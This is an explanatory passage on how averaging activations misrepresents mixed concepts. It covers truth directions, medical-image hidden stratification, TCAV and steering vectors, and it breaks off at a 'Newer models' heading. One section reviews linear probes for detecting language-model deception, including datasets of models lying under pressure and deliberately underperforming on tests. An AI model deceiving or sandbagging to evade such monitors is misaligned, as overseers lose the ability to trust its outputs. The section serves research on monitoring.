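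### Are all concepts ad hoc?

Casasanto and Lupyan (2011), in *Ad hoc cognition*, propose that the stability of concepts may be an illusion. They think people construct every concept, category and word meaning afresh each time they use it, from the cues available at that moment. They defended the idea again in a 2015 chapter, "All Concepts Are Ad Hoc Concepts". They argue that concepts seem stable only because the separate constructions have a lot in common.

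Barsalou replies that this use of "ad hoc" conflates the goal-serving categories he had given that name with the way people's representation of any category, including birds, varies with the situation. He argued for this variability himself in 1987, under names such as "concept instability", so the disagreement is largely about terminology. But the distinction is useful when interpreting averages, because the members of an ad hoc category may be scattered within a single context, while activations for birds could form a compact group in every context and look scattered only when an analyst combines contexts.

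Hernández-Conde (2017), in *Life Cycle of a Concept in the Ad Hoc Cognition Framework*, distinguishes two notions of a concept, which correspond to two stages of its life. Roughly, one is the concept as stored and the other is the concept as someone uses it on a particular occasion. A trained language model has a similar division between its weights, which stay fixed during use, and its activations, which it computes anew for every input. All its activations are "ad hoc" in this sense by construction, so researchers need to measure how much they vary. *Articulating Context-Dependence* criticizes Casasanto and Lupyan for offering no theory of how concepts are structured, and suggests that prototype theory could provide one.

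People's descriptions of a category vary considerably, but within limits. Yeh and Barsalou's participants listed a category's features twice, two weeks apart. On average, 67% of a person's features were the same both times, but only 40% appeared on another person's list. Either a stored concept or similar cues on both occasions could produce the overlap, so the result doesn't settle the dispute.

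### What averaging over contexts does

Suppose a fraction $p_k$ of a category's examples comes from context $k$, where their centroid is $\mu_k$. The overall centroid is the frequency-weighted average

$$\mu=\sum_k p_k\,\mu_k.$$

Within one context, the average squared distance to $\mu$ equals the average squared distance to $\mu_k$ plus $\|\mu_k-\mu\|^2$, by the same identity that makes the mean the best point for squared distance. Averaging this over the contexts gives

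$$\mathbb{E}\|h-\mu\|^2=\sum_k p_k\,\mathbb{E}_k\|h-\mu_k\|^2+\sum_k p_k\,\|\mu_k-\mu\|^2,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_k$ is the average within context $k$. Total spread is therefore the spread within contexts plus the spread between them.

For example, suppose two contexts have centroids at 0 and 10 on a line, each with a variance of 1. If 90% of the examples come from the first context, the overall centroid is at 1 and the total variance is 10. If half come from each, the overall centroid is at 5 and the total variance is 26, though neither context's centroid has moved. An analyst who compared only the overall centroids could easily conclude that the network's concept had changed, when only the mix of examples had.

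The difference of means behaves in the same way. If examples and non-examples come from the contexts in the same proportions, then $\delta=\sum_k p_k\,\delta_k$, where $\delta_k$ is the difference of means within context $k$. Let the direction be $v$ in one context and $-v$ in the other, and let $p$ be the share of the first. Then

$$\delta=p\,v+(1-p)(-v)=(2p-1)\,v.$$

When the two contexts are equally common, the result is zero, even though the category is easy to detect in each of them. With $p=0.7$, the result is $0.4v$, which is identical to the direction from the first context alone once scaled to length 1. If the classes are well separated and have the same midpoint in both contexts, this direction sorts every item correctly in the first context and incorrectly in the second, so its overall accuracy is 70%. With $p=0.3$, the direction is reversed.

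If the proportions differ, the contexts themselves leak into the result. Let $p_k^+$ and $p_k^-$ be the shares of the examples and non-examples that come from context $k$, and $m_k$ the midpoint between the two centroids there. Then

$$\delta=\sum_k\frac{p_k^++p_k^-}{2}\,\delta_k+\sum_k(p_k^+-p_k^-)\,m_k.$$

The last term has nothing to do with the concept. For instance, if most of the true statements come from encyclopedias and most of the false ones from role-play, $\delta$ partly measures the difference between encyclopedias and role-play.

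A trained linear classifier can't solve the $v$ and $-v$ case either. If one coordinate represents the context, as $+1$ or $-1$, and the other represents category membership, with its sign reversed in the second context, the points form the exclusive-or arrangement again, which no flat boundary can separate. A single direction can work in both contexts only if the activations also contain a component that doesn't reverse. If the two directions are $g+v$ and $g-v$, a balanced average cancels $v$ and leaves $g$, so averaging over contexts can be a good way to find the stable component.

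Negation produces a reversal of this kind in a real model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear classifiers to separate true from false statements at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4, a direction learned from statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" worked almost perfectly on new statements of the same form. But in layers 4 to 10 it ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, scoring true ones as false and vice versa. In the middle layers, it worked for both kinds of statement.

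Poulis and colleagues also found that a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer 7, while a stable direction that doesn't reverse accounted for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and by the middle layers the stable direction dominated. Pooling plain and negated statements would therefore cancel most of the signal at layer 7 but much less in later layers.

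### A conversation that reverses a factuality direction

Context can also change more gradually than it does when a "not" is added. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked how a model represents true and false answers as a conversation develops. Most of their experiments used the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3.

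They had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one to reverse the correct answer, and filtered the results by hand. "Yes" was therefore correct as often as "no", so a direction that only detected the word "yes" would do no better than guessing. Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as whether the model has qualia (subjective conscious experiences).

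The researchers attached both possible answers to every question and recorded the activation while the model was processing the word "Yes" or "No". They could then compare a factual answer with a non-factual one, whichever the model would have given itself. A logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions provided the direction, which makes it a CAV rather than a difference of means. They summarised the results with a margin score,

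$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\bigl[\phi(q_i,a_i^+)-\phi(q_i,a_i^-)\bigr],$$

where $\phi$ is the classifier's score before it becomes a probability, $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ is the non-factual one. A positive margin means that, overall, factual answers score higher, and a negative one means that the two have swapped sides. Anything that shifts both answers to a question equally cancels out. Because the score is a sum, though, a few questions with large differences can determine its sign.

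The first test was a short exchange about "opposite day". The user asked for the opposite of every real answer, the model agreed, and two example questions with false answers followed. The direction had cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers in an empty context. The separation became much weaker after the request and reversed after the examples. A direction for ethical answers also reversed.

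Lampinen and colleagues then refitted the factuality direction so that it also worked on opposite day, and replayed two longer conversations. One was a published conversation about the model's consciousness. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras, supposed energy centres in the body, and eventually calls itself a god. In both, the margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic.

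The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the percentage it answered correctly in each context.

| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
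| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

An accuracy of zero indicates a systematic reversal, since a confused model would get about half the questions right. The drop on identity questions shows that a conversation in which the model calls itself a god can affect accuracy even on questions that are supposed to be independent of context.

Gemma had not written either conversation, but the results were similar when the consciousness conversation was repeated with Gemma's own replies. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. The reversals appeared about a third of the way through the layers, as soon as factuality could be decoded reliably, and persisted in later layers. They were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change. Qwen3 14B, from a different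 company, also showed a reversal on opposite day, but it was too inaccurate on the consciousness questions for the longer tests.

Stories changed the margin far less than the conversations did. The margin hardly moved when the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model responded with one about a civilisation inside the sun. It moved somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious.

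The effect of steering could reverse too. Lampinen and colleagues steered the model with another direction, fitted at the token before the answer to predict whether the correct answer was "yes". Adding it made the model more likely to answer "yes" in an empty context and after the consciousness conversation, but less likely after the chakra conversation. The shift is the same each time, but later layers respond to it differently because the rest of their input has changed.

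### What the direction may have tracked

The direction that reversed may track the answer the model is expected to give, so these results don't necessarily mean that the model's representation of truth reversed. Training rewards chat models for factual answers, so in an empty context the expected answer is also the factual one, and a classifier can't distinguish the two. A direction that tracked the expected answer should reverse on opposite day, as this one did.

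To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues refitted the direction after adding opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, labelled according to the real facts. A direction that tracked only the expected answer would be right in the empty context and wrong on opposite day, so it would fit only about half the data. They found a direction that worked in both, so the activations contain something that tracks the real answer even when the model is supposed to say the opposite. But this direction still reversed in the two conversations, much as the original one did.

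The refit rules out only the simplest version of the objection. On opposite day, the speaker knows the real answer and deliberately says something else, whereas in the chakra conversation the character the model is playing seems to mean what it says. A direction that tracked what the current character believes would therefore stay the same on opposite day and reverse in the chakra conversation, as the refitted direction did. Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation, rather than a change in what the model knows. The rapid alternation in the scripted argument supports this, as does a partial recovery in the chakra conversation after one extra exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies.

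The direction might also track whether an answer fits the surrounding text. Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Ravfogel and others suggesting that truth directions can emerge because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. After many false claims about chakras, another false claim about them would then fit better than a true one. The effect would have to be specific to the topic to explain why the generic questions stayed stable. The stories are evidence against a version that depends on content alone, since they also put false claims into the context, but there were only two stories.

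In the two conversations, the margins are consistent with the model's answers. The model got most of its answers wrong on the topics where the margin became negative, so these cases can't distinguish "true according to the model" from "what the model would say here". A conversation in which only the answers or only the margin changed would be more informative. The recordings were also made after the answer was in place, so they can't show that the direction influences the answer. The correct answer to "do you experience qualia?" is also disputable, which is why the researchers included the chakra conversation.

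### Role-play that leaves truth directions in place

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, got a different result with historical characters. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play figures such as Darwin. They used linear classifiers to score false statements the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether. For comparison, they also scored false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. On their scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones.

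Giving the model a character through instructions or examples changed what it said but had little effect on these scores. Fine-tuning Llama on 300 answers in character raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, and a more thorough form of character training raised it by 0.12. The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave more broadly. In the misaligned Llama model, the score of statements denying or endorsing historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The truth direction had also turned by about 55 degrees, so the researchers trained a new classifier for that model.

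Role-play did have some effect. Scores fell less for false statements the character would have believed than for equally false statements the character would have rejected, and under prompting this held for all 15 characters. But the character's false beliefs still scored closer to the false end of the scale than to the true end, whereas in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, true and false statements switched sides.

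Several differences between the studies could explain their disagreement. Sturgeon and colleagues scored complete statements in the user's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues scored answers in the model's turn. The difference in turn alone is probably not the reason, because the results hardly changed when Sturgeon and colleagues moved the statements to the model's turn. The models also differ, and a description of Darwin at the start of a prompt may have less effect than a long conversation in which the model has already made the claims itself. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their classifiers may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear, instead of belief. Applying both kinds of classifier to the same model and conversations would show whether the disagreement comes from the role-play or the measurement.

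## What goes wrong when the centroid is used to detect or explain

In the earlier "or" example, the difference of means detected both groups of members because the groups were equally large. Now put 90% of the members at $(2,0)$ and 10% at $(0,2)$, and keep the non-members at $(0,0)$. The members' centroid, which here equals the difference of means, is

$$\delta = 0.9\,(2,0)+0.1\,(0,2)=(1.8,\ 0.2).$$

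Members of the large group score $(2,0)\cdot\delta=3.6$, members of the small group score 0.4 and non-members score 0. A common threshold is the score of the midpoint between the two centroids, which is 1.64. With that threshold, the detector finds all of the large group and none of the small group, and it raises no false alarms. Its recall, the share of members it finds, is 90%, but recall alone does not show that the missed members all belong to one group.

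The small group doesn't have to be very small for this to happen. If its share is $q$, its members score $4q$ and the threshold is $2[(1-q)^2+q^2]$, so they pass only if $q$ is greater than $1-1/\sqrt2$, or about 29%.

Without noise, any threshold between 0 and 0.4 separates all members from all non-members, so the problem is easy to fix. A trained linear classifier could also find the boundary $x_1+x_2=1$, which treats the two groups alike. But if every coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold no longer works well. Measured along $\delta$, the large group is 1.99 units from the non-members and the small group is only 0.22 units away. A threshold low enough to catch 90% of the small group would also flag about 80% of the non-members.

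Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score non-members higher. If every subtype is compared with the same non-members, the AUC for a mixed category is the average of its subtypes' AUCs, weighted by their size. In the noisy example, the AUC is 0.998 for the large group and 0.62 for the small one, but 0.96 overall, so the AUC can hide a neglected subtype just as recall can.

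### Hidden stratification in medical images

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) described this problem in X-ray classifiers and named it hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A class contains subsets that nobody has labelled, and a model may do much worse on some of them than on the class as a whole.

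Their most worrying example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so a patient who has one is already being looked after, while an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. In the test set, 80% of the cases had a drain. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, compared with a published-looking 0.87 for the class as a whole. (The weighted average of the two would be about 0.91, so the overall figure presumably rests on somewhat different images or labels.)

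A small subtype can account for most of the errors. Another network found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones, which are fractures of the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures were 13% of the total but, by these figures, about seven of the twelve that the network missed.

These were deep networks trained on labels, and no one had averaged their activations. They resemble the 90/10 example in how they were evaluated, because the larger subtype dominates the overall figure. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list rarity, inaccurate labels, subtle visual features and misleading cues as causes of the failures. The chest drain is a misleading cue because a network can use it to recognise most cases without learning what a collapsed lung looks like.

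They also tried to find the subsets automatically, by applying k-means to the network's features for each class and comparing the error rates of the resulting clusters. Drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothorax cases in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. In a set of bone and joint X-rays, the method found almost none of the subsets, although the network's AUC ranged from 0.76 for degenerative disease to 0.98 for images showing surgical hardware.

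Some later methods train a model to do well on its worst group, which requires knowing the groups or approximating them. Others search a network's representations for groups with high error rates. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, object that the groups found this way often mean little to a clinician. Their system estimates properties such as age group and image quality from the image itself, and calibrates the estimates on a small set of images whose properties are known. When they combined it with five training methods on three datasets, accuracy on the worst group rose in 14 of the 15 combinations, though accuracy averaged over the classes fell in four.

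*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out a more basic limitation of clustering. Training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so images that differ only in how a machine recorded them may not form their own cluster, even if the network makes more mistakes on them.

### One TCAV score for two kinds of concept

TCAV counts how often a tiny step along a concept direction raises the class score. If the concept is mixed, that step combines the effects of the concept's subtypes.

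Take "patterned" as the concept and "zebra" as the class. Put striped objects at $(2,0)$, dotted objects at $(0,2)$ and the centroid of random photos at the origin. To keep the arithmetic simple, use the difference of means as the direction. If a share $p$ of the concept photos are striped, then $\delta=(2p,\ 2(1-p))$. Let $a$ be the rate at which the zebra score rises along the striped axis and $b$ the rate along the dotted axis. The effect of a small step along $\delta$ then has the same sign as

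$$p\,a+(1-p)\,b.$$

The table compares the TCAV scores for "striped" and "dotted" as separate concepts with the score for "patterned". In the last row, $b$ varies between zebra photos, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Effect of stripes ($a$) | Effect of dots ($b$) | Striped share ($p$) | Score for "striped" | Score for "dotted" | Score for "patterned" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
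| 1 | −1 | 60% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 40% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | varies around 0 | 10% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.59 |

The top two rows use the same network and zebra photos, but replacing a fifth of the concept photos changes the conclusion from "patterns always favour zebra" to "patterns never favour zebra". In the third row, nine out of ten concept photos show dots, which have no effect on the zebra score, yet "patterned" gets the highest possible score. In the last row, stripes raise the zebra score in every photo, but the score for "patterned" is close to neutral.

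With a trained classifier, the direction may depend less on the proportions. If it is $(1,1)$ for every mix, the opposite effects in the top two rows cancel exactly, and the explanation misses two strong influences. For some mixed concepts, no hyperplane separates examples from non-examples, even though the network encodes the concept well. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) illustrates this with stripes, whose examples and non-examples occupy several separate clusters.

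Part of the trouble is that the TCAV score ignores the size of an effect. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Best of both worlds* with a small network that classified bars as horizontal or vertical. The bars were red or green, but colour was unrelated to the answer, and the network got every test image right. TCAV still rated colour as a significant influence in two of the three layers. The measured effects of colour were smaller than those of orientation, but the score counts only their signs, so it missed this difference. Colour wasn't a mixed concept here, so a false influence doesn't by itself show that a concept needs splitting. Disagreement between layers doesn't show this either, since *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found it for ordinary concepts and classes such as "lionfish" and "sidewalk".

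*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth one, in which an effect close to zero counts as about one half. This would make the score for "patterned" less erratic when stripes and dots have opposite effects, since a slight imbalance in the photos would no longer move it from 0 to 1. But the score would stay near 0.5, which normally means that a concept has no consistent influence, and it wouldn't show that one subtype has a strong positive effect and the other a strong negative one.

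### Deception detectors

Deception is probably a mixed category, since it includes bluffing, withholding information and inventing evidence. Detecting it would help with monitoring language models, and researchers have trained many linear classifiers, called probes, to recognise it from activations.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied probes trained on instruction pairs. Each pair consists of two system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In the default pair, one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers fed in the same factual statement as the model's response under both prompts, recorded the activations and trained a logistic regression to tell which prompt was in use. They left out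 the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe had to detect the effect of the instruction and couldn't rely on whether the statement was true.

The choice of prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUC across 2,000 probes trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B with different prompt pairs, factual statements, layers and selections of tokens. None of the other three choices accounted for more than 2.7%. On the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair's share was 71.0%.

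They then wrote prompt pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as white lies, concealment and forgery, and tested the probes on ten datasets of Gemma's own responses. The default probe had a mean AUC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the specialised probes for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. The gains varied enormously:

| Dataset | Default probe | Best specialised probe |
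|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie about a known fact | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Underperforming on purpose in tests | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying under pressure about a known fact | 0.374 | 0.697 |

An AUC of 0.374 means that the default probe gave the honest response a higher deception score than the deceptive one in 63% of comparisons. Some of these tests give the model a role that calls for lying, such as spokesperson for an aircraft maker. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may treat telling the truth in such roles as deceptive. The probe that did best on this dataset used a prompt about giving the convenient answer even if it is inaccurate.

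There is an obvious objection to the figure of 0.797. The researchers chose the best probe for each dataset using the same data on which they report its score, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. For a useless probe tested on $m$ deceptive and $n$ honest responses, the standard deviation of the AUC is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}.$$

The smallest dataset has 27 of each, which gives 0.079. The best of 16 independent useless probes would score about 0.64 there on average. The dataset on lying under pressure has about 200 responses, and the corresponding figure is 0.57, so selection alone is unlikely to explain a score of 0.697. (The real probes overlap a good deal, which reduces the inflation.)

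Natarajan and colleagues checked for this by generating a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception, so they knew in advance which probe should work. The matching probe beat the default one in 12 of the 16 cases and ranked among the top three probes in eight, compared with about three expected by chance. In a separate check, they picked the best probe on half of each original dataset and tested it on the other half. The same probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

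Matching a probe to the kind of deception therefore seems to help, but neither check shows that an analyst who knew only the kind of deception could reach 0.797 on the original datasets. The paper goes beyond its results when it concludes from the synthetic data that this level is achievable in advance. Several probes also did well on kinds of deception they weren't designed for, and the scores of the 16 probes fell into four clusters, so there are probably fewer distinct directions than names for deception.

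These probes share the centroid's limitation of having one direction for the whole category, although the arithmetic of the 90/10 example doesn't apply to them directly because none is a centroid or a difference of means. The default probe was trained on one narrow kind of deception, like a centroid computed from examples of a single subtype. Probes trained on part of a test dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations usually contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive responses. However, those probes may have relied on peculiarities of each dataset, and the datasets differ in many ways besides the kind of deception.

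### Deception without an instruction

Telling a model to lie is the easiest way to collect examples of lying, but the lies that matter most in practice are those nobody asked for. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed and spontaneous lies in Llama 3.1 70B. Some prompts told the model to be honest or deceptive, while others only described a situation in which it had a reason to deceive. The study computed differences of means separately for made-up claims and for omissions. The instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for made-up claims and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 for random directions, so they are related but still about 60 degrees apart.

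Luikham tested detection with logistic regression. A probe trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed cases with 98% accuracy, averaged over honest and deceptive responses. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 89% on spontaneous cases, compared with 93% for one trained on spontaneous cases. Distinguishing the kinds of deception was much harder, and a classifier trained on instructed examples correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous made-up claims and 39% of omissions. The study covers one model, and another language model judged which spontaneous responses were deceptive.

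In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap. One detector was nearly perfect on prompted deception but close to chance on a small sample of spontaneous deception. How well detection transfers evidently depends on the examples and the detector. A high score on prompted deception is therefore weak evidence that a probe will detect spontaneous deception.

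### Why a stable direction can still be wrong

Analysts often recompute a direction from fresh samples and take comfort if it hardly changes. For a mean, this is almost guaranteed. If the total variance of the members is $V$, the mean of $n$ independently drawn members has a total variance of

$$\frac{V}{n},$$

whatever the shape of the category. Separate subtypes increase $V$, because it includes the spread between them, but the variance of the mean shrinks at the same rate. The increase can also be tiny. For the two clusters described earlier, 20 standard deviations apart in 4096 dimensions, $V$ is 4196, compared with 4096 for a single cluster. The mean of this category, which represents none of its members, is only 2.4% more variable than the mean of a compact one.

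The same holds for directions from trained classifiers. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that under mild conditions the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random non-examples. They proved the same rate for the difference of means, and experiments with images, text, tables and combined image-text models approximately matched it. Their main analysis keeps the concept examples fixed, as analysts usually do because such examples are scarce. The variance in that analysis therefore comes entirely from the non-examples and doesn't show whether the concept examples belong together.

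The significance test Kim and colleagues proposed for TCAV also redraws only the random photos. Suppose stripes and dots have effects of $+1$ and $-1$ on the zebra score, and an analyst happens to collect 16 striped and 14 dotted photos. Each run uses 50 random photos whose coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.5. Before scaling, a step along $\delta$ has an average effect of 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, so the effect is positive in about 91% of runs. With 14 striped and 16 dotted photos, it would be positive in only 9%. Over 500 runs, both results would differ from 0.5 with very high statistical significance, but they would support opposite conclusions about the same network.

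A TCAV score can also remain unstable after its direction has settled. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the score's variance often stops falling as $N$ grows, because for some inputs the concept's effect is close to zero and its sign keeps changing. They recommend averaging over several runs with modest numbers of random photos. Schnoor and colleagues argue for using all the photos to compute one direction and scoring it with their smooth count. Either approach can make a score more reproducible, but neither checks whether the concept has subtypes with different effects.

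Collecting more concept examples doesn't solve the problem if they come from the same source. Wenkmann and Garreau found that larger concept sets generally gave more stable directions, but warn that a larger set can still represent the concept poorly. In the 90/10 example, the direction typically varies by about 2 degrees with a sample of 100 members and about 0.7 degrees with a sample of 1,000. At both sample sizes, the estimates centre on a direction 39 degrees away from $(1,1)$, the direction that would give the two groups equal scores.

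## What goes wrong when the centroid is used to steer

Steering is more demanding than detection because the same shift has to be right for every input, whereas a detector only has to separate members from non-members.

### One shift for every input

The standard method for language models is contrastive activation addition. Suppose a researcher wants to make a model more short-sighted about rewards. One training question asks whether it would prefer 100 dollars after a week (option A) or 10 dollars right now (option B). The procedure has four steps:

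1. Run the question through the model twice, once with the short-sighted answer filled in and once with the patient one.
2. Record the activation at the answer letter in a chosen layer each time, and subtract: $\delta_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$.
3. Average these differences over all the questions to get $\delta$, which is the difference of means.
4. While the model answers new questions, add $\beta\,\delta$ to its activations at the same layer.

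Now suppose the behaviour has $K$ equally common subtypes. Inputs of each subtype require a shift of length $L$, and the required directions are at right angles to one another. Adding $\delta$ then moves every input by $L/K$ in the direction it requires and by $L\sqrt{K-1}/K$ in directions it doesn't. For four subtypes, that is $0.25L$ of useful shift and $0.43L$ of useless shift. Setting $\beta=4$ supplies the full useful shift, but it also adds $1.73L$ that belongs to the other subtypes. The ratio of useless to useful shift is $\sqrt{K-1}$ at any strength. (Some methods, such as *IDEEA* (2026), therefore match each input to a cluster and choose the shift accordingly.)

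In this example steering is weak and imprecise, but it doesn't push the answer the wrong way as long as the useless part has no effect on it. If two subtypes of unequal size require opposite shifts, the average points in the direction the larger one needs and so moves the smaller one the wrong way. The same problem occurs with directions that reverse between contexts.

### Directional agreement

Directional agreement is how closely the differences $\delta_i$ point the same way as their average, $\delta$. The usual measure is the average cosine similarity between each $\delta_i$ and $\delta$. A value of 1 means that all the differences point in the same direction.

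To see what determines it, scale every difference to length 1, call the results $u_1,\dots,u_n$, and let $R$ be the length of their mean. The average cosine similarity between the $u_i$ and their mean is exactly $R$. Squaring the length of the mean gives $n^2$ dot products, divided by $n^2$. Of these, $n$ pair a vector with itself and equal 1, while the other $n(n-1)$ are cosine similarities between different vectors. If their average is $\bar c$, then

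$$R^2=\frac1n+\Bigl(1-\frac1n\Bigr)\bar c.$$

If the directions are unrelated, $\bar c\approx 0$ and $R\approx 1/\sqrt n$, which is about 0.06 for 250 pairs. For $K$ equal-sized subtypes at right angles to each other, a fraction $1/K$ of the cosines are 1 and the rest are 0, so $R\approx 1/\sqrt K$, or 0.5 for four subtypes.

A behaviour with no subtypes can also give an $R$ of about 0.5. Suppose every difference is a shared shift $v$ plus random noise $\sqrt3$ times as long as $v$. In a space with many dimensions, the noise is nearly at right angles to $v$ and to the noise in other pairs. Each difference is then about twice as long as $v$, the cosine between any two is about $1/4$, and $R$ is about 0.5.

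The answer letters can have the same effect, because the difference between a short-sighted and a patient answer is partly the difference between B and A. If the short-sighted answer is B half the time and A the other half, the differences are $v+w$ and $v-w$, where $w$ is the part due to the letters. If $w$ is at right angles to $v$ and $\sqrt3$ times as long, $R$ is again 0.5.

| What the differences consist of | Cosines between differences | What the average contains |
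|---|---|---|
| Four subtypes at right angles | 1 for a quarter, 0 for the rest | A quarter of each subtype's shift |
| A shared shift plus noise | All near 0.25 | The shared shift, with little noise |
| A shared shift plus or minus a letter component | 1 for half, −0.5 for the rest | The shared shift alone |

The average is a compromise only in the first case. In the third case, the differences do form two separate groups, but they are unrelated to the behaviour, and averaging correctly cancels them. Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that a category has subtypes, and even when clusters are visible, the subtypes may not matter.

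*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Joschka Braun, points out that agreement also depends on how the examples are paired. Pairing each positive example with a negative one from a different question leaves $\delta$ unchanged but would usually lower the agreement, because differences between the questions would no longer cancel.

### Thirty-six behaviours in Llama 2

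In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether agreement predicts successful steering. They used Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model, and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each set about a different behaviour or attitude. They computed each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. They measured how far steering moved the model's preference between each question's two answers, in logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities).

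They also tested seven types of training prompt, which differed in whether they had the answer filled in, began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or included five worked examples. All seven moved the model in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly the best. But steering moved 29% to 43% of the test samples the wrong way, depending on the prompt type. Across individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%, and a direction unrelated to the behaviour should give about 50%.

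Steering had larger effects and moved fewer samples the wrong way on datasets with higher directional agreement. The same was true of datasets whose positive and negative activations were better separated along $\delta$, with a larger gap between the two means relative to the spread around them. These two predictors are correlated, so they aren't independent evidence.

Braun's thesis also reports that the individual differences were, on average, about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If the differences within a dataset have similar lengths, this ratio is $1/R$, so $R$ was about 0.5 in the best cases and below 0.25 in the worst. If these values came from equal subtypes at right angles, there would have to be about four subtypes for the behaviours that steer well and more than 16 for those that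 steer badly. That many subtypes is hard to believe for one set of similar questions, so much of the disagreement in direction probably comes from something else.

The separability results also suggest that activations in the least steerable datasets are widely spread, because the two classes overlapped along $\delta$. Compact subtypes alone would lower the agreement but leave the classes cleanly separated along $\delta$, as in the earlier "or" example.

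The thesis concludes that complex distributions with several peaks do not cause unreliable steering, because the lengths of the differences had a single peak in every dataset. But there could still be subtypes, since four subtypes whose shifts have the same length but point in different directions would also produce a single peak. The single peak does make it less likely that steering fails because some inputs require a much longer shift than others.

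Random noise in the pairs doesn't fully explain this either, because it averages out. In the noise example above, the mean of 250 differences would be only about 6 degrees from the true direction. Even with enough noise to lower $R$ to 0.25, it would be within about 14 degrees. Vectors measured from repeated samples of 200 or more pairs had cosine similarities above 0.99 with each other. When such a vector moves half the inputs the wrong way, either it contains something systematic that averaging can't remove, or inputs respond differently to the same shift. Mixed categories could cause both problems, but they aren't the only possible cause.

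Nor does raising the agreement necessarily help. Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts increased it considerably. For prompts with an instruction and no filled-in answer, ten pairs were enough to get very close to the final vector. Yet these vectors steered no better than the others. A likely reason is that every pair contained the same two contrasting instructions, which add the same component to every difference whether or not it affects the behaviour. (All the tests used one plain prompt format, which may have put the other vectors at a disadvantage.)

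Steering vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in different directions when they came from different prompt types, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. But behaviours that were hard to steer with one prompt type tended to be hard to steer with the others. Braun and colleagues take this to mean that such behaviours have no single coherent direction in the model, though they allow that the training questions may instead fail to bring out the behaviour consistently.

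### Newer models

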